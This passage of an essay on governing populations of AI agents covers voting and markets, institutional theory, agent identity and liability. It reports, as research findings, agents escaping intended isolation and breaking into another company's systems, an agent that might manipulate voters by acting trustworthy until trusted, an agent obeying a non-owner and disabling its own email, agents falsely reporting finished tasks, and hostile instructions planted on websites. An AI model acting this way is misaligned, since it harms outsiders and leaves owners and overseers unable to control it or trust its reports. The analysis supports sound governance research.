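where the *c*s are the amounts that its members spend. Five supporters who spend 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 has a strength of 36. The supporters win although they spent only 20 in total, because the formula favours many modest contributions over one large one.

If the supporters lead by a wide enough margin, the agent gets a licence for a limited amount of computing, and its chips stop when the licence runs out. A separate safety rule caps that amount no matter how popular the agent is.

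The formula works only if each participant's identity is known. If the opponent poses as three people who spend 12 each, the opponent's strength rises to 108 and the opponent beats the supporters. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves more generally that, in blockchain votes, rules that give large holders less than proportional power fail when holders can cheaply divide their money among many accounts. Chandra and colleagues assume that somebody has verified each person's identity.

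They don't claim that their system suits every agent. It works best under these conditions:

- The agent affects a limited group of people whom somebody can identify, and who have the standing to authorise it.
- Its effects matter, but people can reverse them.
- It needs more computing to do more, so a computing budget really restrains it.
- Some people want it to run and others don't.
- Somebody can reliably check what it did.
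- It runs repeatedly, so people can reconsider.

Governing agents by vote suits an agent that allocates a city's electricity, but not a weapon, because nobody can undo its effects, or a personal assistant, which has one user and therefore no electorate. It also wouldn't suit the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they harmed outsiders who belonged to no group that could have voted on them.

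Chandra and colleagues think the main unsolved problem is that an agent may manipulate its own voters. It could behave well until it has won their trust, or flood them with messages that look like public support. The system also governs one agent at a time, so it would have to be extended before people could use it to judge harm that many agents cause together.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, make a broader case for public control. They call algorithms institutions because algorithms set rules that structure how people interact, and they note that AI agents both set such rules and act under them. Agents are usually overseen by adding more AI systems, which in their view leaves people less and less room to decide. They want people to define and record each agent's objectives, lead the audits and help design the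 rules in local trials.

Almeida and colleagues' position conflicts in part with Evans and colleagues' plan for AI systems that audit one another. But Almeida and colleagues accept that manual checks are too slow, so they still need automated oversight. A workable compromise might let AI systems check every action while people set the standards and audit a sample of the checks. Almeida and colleagues don't say who would elect or appoint those people, or how to settle disputes among them.

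### What no voting rule or market can do

Even with a perfect list of voters, some goals are out of reach. Suppose three agents rank three plans.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two of three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, AgentCity's voting method gives a three-way tie. Its tie-breaker favours the option with the smallest worst defeat, but here each option loses once, by two votes to one. If the group compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. Starting with A against B makes C the winner, and starting with B against C makes A the winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every way of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few modest conditions.

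Voters can also gain by misstating their preferences. Suppose the plan with the most votes wins, 40 agents want A, 35 want B, and 25 want C but prefer B to A. Those 25 do better by voting for B. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that doesn't rely on chance and has three or more possible outcomes either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards such misstatement. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this theorem and argue only that agents would lose more than they gained by manipulating AgentCity's votes. That is harder to rely on with AI agents than with people, because a voter usually needs to know how others will vote to manipulate the result, and an agent can estimate how its copies will vote from its own preferences.

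Markets have a similar limit. Suppose one agent can supply an hour of computing at a cost of 40, another values it at 70, and neither knows the other's figure. A designer can make truthful reporting each agent's best choice by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can improve its own price by lying, but the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and somebody else has to supply the other 30. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no scheme can complete every worthwhile trade while also keeping truthful reporting the best choice, leaving both sides free to refuse, and needing no outside money.

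Ghoroghi complains that recent proposals for governing language-model agents rebuild older theories but leave out their impossibility theorems. This criticism is a little unfair to AgentCity's work on voting but applies better to its market, where a winning bidder's pay depends on its own bid, so agents have a reason to ask for more than a job costs them. Ghoroghi wants designers to choose openly which property to give up and what loss to accept. That choice would need a constitutional rule, since buyers, sellers and whoever covers the shortfall would each prefer a different answer.

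## Functionalist and systems theories of agent societies

Designers of constitutions for AI agents have mostly borrowed the offices in them from states. In the 1950s the American sociologist Talcott Parsons proposed a general account of what any society needs to last, which a designer could use to look for gaps in a constitution. Parsons was a functionalist, which means he explained the parts of a society by what they contribute to the whole, much as a biologist explains the heart by its pumping.

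### Four functions and sixteen cells

Parsons held that a lasting social system must do four things, whose initials spell AGIL:

- **Adaptation:** it gets resources from its surroundings and makes them usable, mainly through the economy.
- **Goal attainment:** it chooses collective goals and organises people to reach them, mainly through government.
- **Integration:** it holds its members together and settles their conflicts, through shared norms and law.
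- **Latency:** it preserves its values and passes them on to newcomers, through families and schools, for example.

Each of these parts is also a system, so it faces the same four problems. An economy has to raise capital (adaptation), produce goods (goal attainment), combine labour and capital in new ways (integration) and keep people committed to honouring contracts (latency). Dividing the other three parts in the same way gives 16 smaller parts, and dividing each of those gives 64.

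Parsons also ranked the four parts. Values guide the community's norms, which limit the government, which directs the economy. This is roughly how a thermostat, which uses very little energy, controls a furnace that uses a great deal. The parts affect each other through money, power, influence and commitment to values.

### An institution for every cell

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, assigns an institution to each cell for agents that meet on the open internet without a common operator.

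| Group | Its four institutions | One example | What fails without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Investment, production, innovation, commitment to shared standards | A service that tests a new skill before agents can install it | Malicious skills spread, and governance has no funds |
| Government | Administration, executive, legislature, constitution | A constitution that software can read | Whoever controls the infrastructure decides case by case |
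| Community | Representation of interests, membership and enforcement, courts, identity standards | A panel that hears appeals against suspensions | Agents have no remedy for mistakes, and offenders return under new names |
| Values | Certification, socialisation, moral community, ultimate values | A test of behaviour that agents take before joining | Values drift unnoticed as operators replace their agents |

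Ruan warns that building only some of these institutions can be worse than building none. Enforcement without a court can exclude agents that have done nothing wrong, and monitoring without socialisation punishes agents for breaking norms that nobody taught them.

Ruan, who belongs to the NetX Foundation, favours enforcement by blockchain here as in AgentCity.

### A dispute over a translation

Suppose a shop's agent pays another agent 40 to translate a catalogue of 500 products. The seller delivers 440 entries and explains that the other 60 products are discontinued. The shop's agent asks for 4.80 back.

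1. Identity standards link both agents to their owners. The seller put down a deposit when it joined, under rules set by the investment institution.
2. Both agents used a shared standard for orders, so they agree on what the shop's agent wrote.
3. A court decides whether "the catalogue" included discontinued products, and publishes its reasons for use in later cases. The constitution gives the court this power, and the administration pays for it.
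4. The enforcement body takes 4.80 from the deposit and records the breach.
5. The executive finds that other buyers have had the same trouble. The legislature then requires sellers to declare anything they leave out, because honesty towards customers is among the population's ultimate values. The socialisation body adds the new rule to the test for newcomers.

The dispute over 4.80 thus involves eleven of the sixteen institutions. A marketplace that held the payment until the buyer accepted the work could have settled it alone, much as a card company does when a customer disputes a charge. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1949 that different arrangements can serve the same function. The dispute shows that agents need somebody to interpret orders and return money, but not that they need a separate body for each task. The best reason for separate bodies is that a marketplace that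 depends on sellers' commissions may not judge sellers fairly.

### Scoring OpenClaw

Ruan used the scheme to assess OpenClaw, the framework behind most of Moltbook's agents, along with the skill marketplace, wallets, payment systems and social networks built around it. The assessment used public evidence, up to March 2026, about more than fifty projects. Ruan asked four questions about each institution. For a yes answer, a mechanism was supposed to have either dedicated infrastructure or a published specification, as well as a record of use and a purpose specific to governance.

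| Question | Institutions with a yes, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does it have the infrastructure it needs? | 9 |
| Does it actively do its job? | 3 |
| Does it work with other institutions? | 0 |
| Does it rest on written values or principles? | 0 |

The total was 12 out of 64, or 19%. The economy scored five out of 16, government and community three each, and values one.

An attack in January 2026 illustrates the gaps. The security firm Koi.ai found 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace. The project responded by adding malware scanning and a way to hide bad skills. But the attacker had no deposit to lose and could return with any GitHub account more than a week old. The shop's agent would also have had little recourse, because Ruan found no court or appeals body of any kind.

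The exact percentage is not very reliable. Ruan calls 19% a maximum, but scoring the doubtful cases more generously gives 30%. Ruan also says that coordination stays at zero under the generous scoring, although two of the seven added points are for coordination. Two raters reportedly reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the paper lists eight initial disagreements in 64 judgements, which would limit kappa to about 0.75. The order of the groups is more reliable, since values come last under every scoring.

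A larger problem is that the assessment treats the language model inside an agent as raw capability without values. Developers train models to follow principles, so agents arrive with some socialisation. The assessment also leaves out the ordinary courts, which have authority over the agents' owners. The narrower finding is that OpenClaw lacks institutions of its own that are accountable to the whole population.

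The score also does not show that the missing institutions caused any harm. Ruan accepts that the theory would lose force if an ecosystem with fewer than eight of the sixteen institutions stayed cooperative and aligned. Testing this would require following several ecosystems over time, but the paper scores only one.

The gap in values plausibly exists because developers earn money from building payment systems and wallets but not from monitoring a population's values. Ruan found the same gap in tools that dozens of other teams had built for agents.

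### Does a need explain an institution?

Critics of functionalism object that an institution's usefulness doesn't explain how it arises. Agents would benefit from a court, but the benefit alone doesn't create one. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1982 that such explanations need a mechanism that links the benefit to the institution's existence. Selection could be that mechanism if ecosystems without courts lost their users to those with courts. The objection matters for OpenClaw, where the group that Ruan considers most important for keeping agents aligned is also the emptiest.

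A checklist for designers mostly avoids this objection, because the designer's decision to build the court explains why it exists. Ruan presents the sixteen institutions as a specification and does not predict that agents will comply with them. But the checklist still assumes that a population without these functions will fail. It also needs a designer with the money and authority to act on it. Ruan suggests OpenClaw's planned foundation, national AI safety institutes and standards bodies, and thinks the first institutions could run on $1–5 million a year. Ruan concedes that nobody has fully answered who should design the institutions that guard values.

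### Order for whom?

Another classic objection is that social order may serve the powerful. Ruan cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that people can use a list of "necessary" institutions to present the interests of dominant groups as everybody's needs. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so one company now controls the platform where many agents build their reputations. Ruan proposes voting rules that limit the influence of wealth, delays before constitutional changes take effect, and a right to leave, but admits that some of these have failed in practice.

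The checklist offers no protection, because it is deliberately neutral about which values a population holds. Ruan says that the European Union's fundamental rights or China's core socialist values could fill the same cell. A high score therefore does not show whom the institutions serve.

Functionalists also tend to treat conflict as a fault, but the sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that it can help a group, for instance by prompting it to make new rules. Conflict between AI agents can also help people outside the group. If two sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high, a third that undercuts them disrupts that cooperation and benefits buyers.

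Ruan accepts that the scheme favours stability, but replies that a population with hardly any institutions needs stability first. Ruan also suggests that founding values should expire unless the population renews them. Expiry would help, but the rest of the reply conflicts with Ruan's argument for acting soon. Ruan argues that institutions founded early last longer, which means that early mistakes would last longer too.

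### Do the sixteen follow from the theory?

The number sixteen follows from Parsons's scheme, but the choice of institution for each cell is largely Ruan's. For example, Parsons's cell for kinship becomes the training and testing of new agents, with the operator as parent. Ruan calls the mapping an interpretive heuristic and accepts that other theories would give different lists. The scheme also gives a designer no reason to stop at sixteen cells rather than four or sixty-four.

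Ruan does try to derive what each institution should be like. In Parsons's theory, a community values its members for their particular ties, while a court has to apply the same rules to everyone. Ruan argues that a court inside the community group should be impartial rather than favour well-connected agents, because the community needs impartial judgement to hold together, and calls this mismatch between group and institution a "productive inversion". Impartial courts are a good idea, but the theory hardly predicts them if both a match and a mismatch count as successes.

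The list is still useful as a set of questions. Ruan compared it with five existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and Singapore's guidance on AI agents. All five covered quality control, but none covered how newly created agents take on a population's norms. Elinor Ostrom's principles for shared resources also omit this, perhaps because the fishers and farmers she studied already shared values.

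### Communications instead of persons

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann studied with Parsons and kept the idea of social systems, but changed what they consist of. In his theory, society consists of communications, and people belong to its surroundings. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, explains that for Luhmann each communication combines three selections:

- **Information:** out of everything it could report, the translating agent reports that the catalogue is ready.
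- **Utterance:** it sends a formal delivery notice, when it could have mentioned the fact in passing.
- **Understanding:** the shop's agent distinguishes what the notice reports from the act of sending it, and may suspect that the seller sent it early to get paid.

The receiver completes the communication, even if it misunderstands the sender. The shop's complaint is then a new communication that responds to the previous one. Unexpressed thoughts are not part of the communication.

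The sociologist Elena Esposito applied this to algorithms under the name "artificial communication". As Fenoglio presents her account, an algorithm takes part in communication if people interpret its output, respond to it, and find it neither random nor fully predictable. The algorithm need not understand or intend anything, so a researcher can study how its messages shape later ones without first deciding whether it has a mind.

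The approach suits populations whose members don't last, such as the wiki's agents. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*, built a simulator of human discussion on online platforms along these lines. At each step it draws new posts, *Y*, from a probability distribution that depends on the public record so far, *H*, and on outside events, *E*:

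*Y*(t+1) ~ *p*( · | *H*(t), *E*(t+1))

The simulator predicts how many people will post, picks them from a pool, writes their posts and adds the posts to the record. It does not carry any individual's state of mind from one step to the next. Averaged over five language models, the attitudes in its posts diverged 35% less from those in real posts than an earlier simulator's did, even though the earlier one was given in advance the people who would post. The improvement depended on a pool of users specific to each event. With an outside pool, the new simulator did worse than the earlier one on at least two of the five models.

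Esposito's account doesn't entirely remove the question of minds, because its receivers are people. When one agent writes to another, somebody has to decide whether a fitting reply counts as understanding. If it does, agents can form a social system among themselves, but if understanding requires a mind, we still have to ask whether the receiving agent has one. Fenoglio holds that the conventions agents form in naming games count as norms only if people eventually treat them as norms. An operator can often leave the question of minds open, since a message such as GO can set off a break-in whether or not the agent that reads it has a mind.

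### Why Luhmann gives a rule-maker less to go on

Luhmann's theory explains how one communication leads to another, but not which communications are correct or justified. Fenoglio considers this its main limit and says that Esposito's theory has it too. Both theories can describe how the delivery notice led to a complaint, but a judge couldn't use either to decide whether the seller owes the shop 4.80.

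Luhmann also doubted that one part of society can steer another. Law sorts events into legal and illegal, while the economy sorts them into payments and non-payments. A legal ban therefore affects a market only as a cost, much as the Israeli parents seem to have treated the fine for lateness as a price. If he is right, values can't direct the economy from the top the way Parsons's ranking requires.

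Ruan answers that a blockchain can enforce the ranking mechanically. The software rejects any payment that the rules don't allow, so nobody has to interpret a command. But Ruan admits that this works only where code can apply the rule, and classifies all four institutions in the values group as dependent on human judgement. This answer is therefore weakest at the top of the ranking, where control is supposed to begin. In the translation dispute, software could hold the shop's money until delivery, but someone would still have to decide what "the catalogue" meant.

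Luhmann's theory suggests that an operator should look at the record of messages. If a population consists of connected messages, stopping the agents may achieve little while that record stays open. The July message board, for example, was still open when a later group began using it. But the theory gives no way to tell which records are worth keeping.

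## Identity, membership and responsibility

Luhmann could describe a society without listing its members, but anyone who wants to trust an agent, punish it or count its vote has to know which agent it is. This is harder than identifying a person, because a person's body keeps their memories, name and obligations together, whereas an agent's weights, memory, account and operator can each change without the others changing.

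### Five changes to a bakery's agent

Suppose a bakery runs an agent that buys its flour. The agent has a year of notes on suppliers and an account on a marketplace. On Wednesday it promises a mill that it will take 200 sacks in March. The table lists five things the bakery might do next.

| Change | Same weights? | Same memory? | Same account? | Same operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: the bakery starts a second agent on the same model, with empty notes and a new account | Yes | No | No | Yes |
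| Fork: the bakery duplicates the agent and its notes, and opens a new account for the duplicate | Yes, for both | Yes, for both | For one of them | Yes, for both |
| Restored backup: after a fault, the bakery reloads Monday's notes | Yes | Only up to Monday | Yes | Yes |
| New model: the bakery keeps everything except the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sale: another firm buys the agent with its notes and account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

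Weights are the worst guide to an agent's identity, because every customer running the same model would then have the same agent. Memory is a better guide. John Locke argued in 1694 that someone is the same person as yesterday if they can remember doing what that person did, and he called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign praise and blame. But by this test the restored agent never made Wednesday's promise, which suits the bakery but not the mill. After the fork, two agents remember making the promise. The mill might get orders for 400 sacks if both place the order, or for none if each leaves it to the other. Derek Parfit, who imagined one person dividing into two, concluded in 1984 that identity is not what matters, and that we should ask how much of someone's memory and character carries over.

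*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance for engineers as a model and its supporting software, set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. A fork is therefore a second instance. The definition does not specify how much history an instance can lose before it becomes a different one, or whether it remains the same instance when its model changes.

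Replacing an agent's model can matter a great deal to those who deal with the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an online community of people with AI companions. New models sometimes responded so differently to the same chat history that losing the old model could feel like a death. For the mill, the loss would be practical, because it would no longer know the buyer's habits.

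### What reputation, punishment and votes each need

A reputation is used to predict how an agent will behave, so it should follow whatever produces that behaviour. Suppose the bakery's agent has paid late in 4 of 200 deals, or 2%, and then moves to a model that pays late in 20%. After 20 more deals it will have about 8 late payments in 220, and the marketplace will show a rate of 3.6% rather than 20%. Wiping the record at every change of model would be worse, because careful operators would lose their good records when they upgraded and careless ones could easily escape their bad records by switching. The marketplace could instead mark the date of the change and show the results before and after it separately.

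Whom or what to punish depends on the purpose of the punishment. If the aim is to take a faulty agent out of use, removing one instance achieves little when the fault is in weights or instructions that its copies share. If the aim is to reform the agent, restoring it from an earlier backup may erase what it learned. Deterrence works mainly through whoever loses the money, so an operator should still owe a fine after restoring its agent from a backup. Votes should be allotted per person or per operator, since one operator can start as many agents as it likes.

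Leibo and colleagues ask only whether a distinction makes a practical difference. They want each agent to be "addressable", with a stable name that others can use to find it and hold it to its obligations. For the promise to the mill, the best address is the account together with the bakery behind it. The restored agent and the agent with the new model then have to honour the promise, but the forked duplicate does not. Anyone who bought the agent would need to take on its debts along with its account.

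### One operator posing as many

In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur gave the name "Sybil attack" to the practice of one party posing as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives an example in which one agent registers under four names and uses three of them to praise the fourth until a stranger trusts it. If the reputation system could link all four names to one operator, it could ignore the praise. Counting people instead of accounts can give a very different result, as it did on Moltbook.

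An agent can escape a fine by switching identities. This is harder for people, who can't easily change their face and acquaintances to escape a bad reputation. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that switches identities to a "phoenix company", whose owners close it to shed its debts and reopen it under another name. They describe two ways to make switching harder.

An individualist system gives each agent a permanent identifier, tied to its operator if it has one, and punishes the agent that did the harm. An agent counts as new if it starts from default settings, with its own cryptographic keys and nothing carried over from an earlier agent. By this test, the bakery's copy would be new but its fork would not. If registrars had punished an operator, they could refuse to register its new agents or put those agents on probation.

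A relational system, loosely inspired by Confucian ethics, identifies an agent by its roles, such as whom it reports to and which organisation it belongs to. The agent can't operate until a supervisor agrees to monitor it, and any agents it creates inherit its reputation. When it causes harm, its supervisor and colleagues may face extra checks too. This makes it difficult for an agent to start afresh, because another organisation has to accept part of the risk. The system is also harder on innocent agents, since a harmless agent from a disgraced lineage would struggle to find a supervisor, and so might one from a small, unknown firm.

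### How an identifier would work

Chan and colleagues describe most of the tools that either system would need. For the bakery and the mill, they would work roughly like this:

1. Somebody checks who the bakery is and links the agent to it. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when, say, the mill has to sue.
2. An auditor signs certificates about the agent, for example that it deletes confidential information after use or that a person reviews its actions.
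3. The agent receives a unique ID, which cryptography protects against forgery. The ID leads to the certificates and, for those entitled to it, the link to the bakery. If the agent starts other agents, their IDs lead back to it.
4. Before agreeing to anything, the mill's agent reads the ID and checks that the certificates are genuine and belong to this agent.
5. The bakery and the mill each keep a signed log of what their own agents did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which recommends such logs, notes that a signature doesn't prove that an action took place. It shows that the bakery has committed itself to that version of events.
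6. If something goes wrong, the mill files an incident report that quotes the ID, and the marketplace may be able to reverse the transaction.

A certificate is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than websites without it.

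By August 2026 the technical standards for such IDs were mature. The holder of a decentralised identifier can prove control of it with a cryptographic key, without a central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about that holder. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself when it requests a web page. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that the missing part is an issuer everyone trusts. Websites have Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates automatically, but nobody has had both the money and the standing to do the same for agents. Issuers also have no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been withdrawn. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

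Closed networks are further ahead. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf.

For agents without an ID, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing them through the company that supplies their model. An investigator puts a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it, and the company searches its records for the canary to find the account. Because an evasive operator could paraphrase the text, the paper also proposes a second type of canary that lies in the text's meaning, and filtering it out makes the agent worse at its task. Detection with plain canaries was near-perfect on real agents when nobody was trying to avoid it. The method needs no general register, but it relies on the supplier's records, so it can't trace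 an agent that runs on downloaded weights on its operator's own computer.

### Privacy and open access

All of this involves collecting information about people. Chan and colleagues warn that this information could be stolen, and that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. For example, a worker whose agent sends a newspaper evidence of pollution has good reason to hide that the agent is theirs. IDs can also help attackers, because someone who knows which websites an agent often visits can plant hostile instructions there.

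An ID could reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent. That would often be enough for the mill, which doesn't need the baker's name as long as a court could get it.

Open access is harder to protect. Commercial platforms can give IDs to their own agents but have no incentive to give them to anyone else's, so a person who runs an agent at home may have nowhere to get one. If marketplaces turned away agents without IDs, the issuers would in effect decide who could trade. Compulsory deposits would burden the smallest operators most. Leibo and colleagues also fear a market in which poor people sell agents their proof of being human. They suggest making these credentials non-transferable, but software can't easily stop people from taking money to log in for an agent.

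Chan and colleagues accept that tying agents to people won't be appropriate everywhere. The requirement could get stricter the more an agent can do, so that an agent would need ID to move money but not to comment on a forum.

### Who was responsible for Ash?

An experiment in February 2026 shows that responsibility can be unclear even when everyone knows who owns an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, email and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail.

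The study separates three roles. The owner sets up an agent and can change its permissions, the provider supplies the model, and a non-owner has no authority over the agent. The agents did not reliably respect the difference between owners and non-owners. In one of eleven case studies, a non-owner called Natalie gave a secret to Ash, an agent owned by Chris, and then asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed the more drastic step of disabling its own email client, asked Natalie to confirm, and then did it.

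Natalie asked for this, but the owner's side had given Ash wide powers, and Ash's model accepted her instructions. The researchers had also not followed OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Shapira and colleagues do not apportion blame. They conclude that such cases raise unresolved questions about accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for the resulting harm. They mean the responsibility of people and institutions, and do not claim that the agents are legal persons.

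The researchers also found that people could fool agents by posing as someone else, and they warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted them, so activity logs should come from the software around an agent, not from the agent's own reports. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often these occur.

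### Operators, agents or everyone involved

The most familiar position is that people are responsible for their agents. When an ordinary machine causes harm, we blame the operator if it worked as designed and the manufacturer if it didn't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise recommends that an identifiable party be responsible for each agent, as managers are for their staff. This gives the people who can change an agent a reason to do so.

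An operator may object that it neither ordered nor foresaw what its agent did. One reply is strict liability, which makes somebody pay for harm without proof of carelessness, as the law in many places does for keepers of dangerous animals. Another objection is that one company may have trained the model, a second fine-tuned it and a third supplied the data. Those companies can divide the cost by contract, as long as the victim has somebody to sue.

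Sometimes no person can be held responsible for an agent. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. They propose giving such agents limited legal standing. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community grants for practical reasons and can grant separately, so an agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote. Nobody would first have to decide whether the agent is conscious.

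Their main precedent is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They also cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with, which capped the owner's liability. Agents could similarly be required to hold capital or insurance.

A cap on liability protects owners at the victims' expense. If an agent with a fund of 10,000 causes damage of 100,000, the victim loses 90,000 unless somebody else has to pay. An operator might therefore prefer its agent to have legal standing. Seizing an agent also works less well than seizing a ship, because the agent may not be worth selling and can copy itself before the court acts. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest seizing the agent's registration, after which law-abiding marketplaces and model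 providers would refuse to serve it. That would not stop an agent that runs on downloaded weights and deals only with others outside the system. Legal standing is more attractive as a last resort for ownerless agents than as a replacement for operator liability when a court can find the operator.

In other cases, many operators contribute to a harm that none of them caused alone. Suppose ten firms' agents each send 15 requests a second to a service that can handle 100, and it crashes, costing its owner 100,000. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Each firm can truthfully say that it would, because the other nine sent 135 requests a second.

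Courts have faced similar problems. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered a woman's claim against makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not show which company had made it, and the court held that each could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. By analogy, each of the ten firms would pay 10,000, and if one were bankrupt, the service's owner would bear that loss. Under joint and several liability, the owner could collect the full 100,000 from any of the firms, which would then share it among themselves. This protects the victim better and gives firms a reason to care whose agents theirs mix with. A court with reliable logs could count only the traffic above a safe 10 requests a second, which would be fairer to a firm that had kept its agents to that level.

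Nobody could collect money from the ten firms' agents as a group. Grinbaum observes that the agents on the July message board had no institution that would let anyone hold them collectively responsible. He warns that stories about a "rogue AI collective" may draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

### Three tiers of common governance

How much of this anyone can enforce depends on what the operators have in common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. It is an analysis and does not commit the Australian government to any action.

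| Tier | Who governs | Controls available | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | An ID and a named owner for each agent, full logs, and a shutdown that also stops any agents it started | Nothing in principle, though staff may not keep up |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Shared IDs, signed logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes | A view inside the others' agents, and the power to undo a deal alone |
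| Open environments | No common authority | Limits on one's own agents, distrust of all others, and voluntary credentials | Compulsory IDs, common rules and a shutdown that reaches everyone |

In one example, a manager authorised an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realised that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrected it partway through the negotiation. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it agreed to a price above the new limit. If the seller's agent belonged to the same company, the company could cancel the deal. In a marketplace with common rules, the buyer would have to use the dispute procedure. In an open environment, the buyer would have to rely on the seller's goodwill or a lawsuit. Making the agent check its authority again before committing would have prevented the mistake in all three settings.

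Only the controls an organisation applies to its own agents, such as narrow permissions, spending caps and logs, remain available at all three tiers. In open environments, the organisation's two main options are to restrict an agent to a narrow task or to give it broad freedom and rely on voluntary standards to establish whom it is dealing with. The infrastructure for the second option is still immature.

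An organisation may be in a more exposed tier than it realises. A help desk built for human customers has outside agents in it as soon as a customer sends an agent to ask questions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that organisations enter a tier by choosing to operate there, but the July incident fits this poorly. OpenAI controlled all the agents and meant to isolate them, yet they got into another company's systems. The framework covers agents that an outsider lures beyond their intended environment, but these agents got out without being lured. It would be safer to classify a deployment by where its agents could go.

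### Public rules for agents

Much of the recent public guidance on AI concerns a single system and the people who deal with it, but some older laws on electronic contracts apply directly when two agents make a deal.

| Jurisdiction | Recent AI rules and standards | Law on contracts made by automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Mostly a matter for member states |
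| United States | The standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 | The E-SIGN Act (2000) protects contracts made by "electronic agents" if the law can attribute the agents' actions to the person bound |
| Singapore | The government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 | Under the Electronic Transactions Act (2010), a contract between two automated systems can be valid although no person reviewed it |
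| China | Since September 2025, online services have had to label AI-generated content | Under the E-Commerce Law (2018), contracts made by an automated system bind the party that uses it |

The American initiative comes closest to the problems of agent populations, because it prioritises identity, authorisation and security. But it is a programme for developing standards and doesn't itself oblige operators to do anything. Singapore's framework is guidance, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists it among sources on governing single agents. The EU's duty to inform people doesn't apply when the mill's agent talks to the bakery's, though Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could help companies comply with the duty.

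The contract laws predate language-model agents, but they settle much of the mill's case. In the United States, Singapore and China, the bakery couldn't get out of the order merely because no person had approved it. The mill might still have to prove that the agent was acting for the bakery, and an ID would help it do that. These laws do little for outsiders, such as buyers who pay more because sellers' agents keep prices high, or for the owner of the crashed service, who may have had no contract with the ten firms.

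The EU has also revised its law on defective products, and the new version covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. But only individuals, not firms, can claim, and they have to show that a product was defective. That could be impossible if ten agents each worked as designed but together caused the damage.
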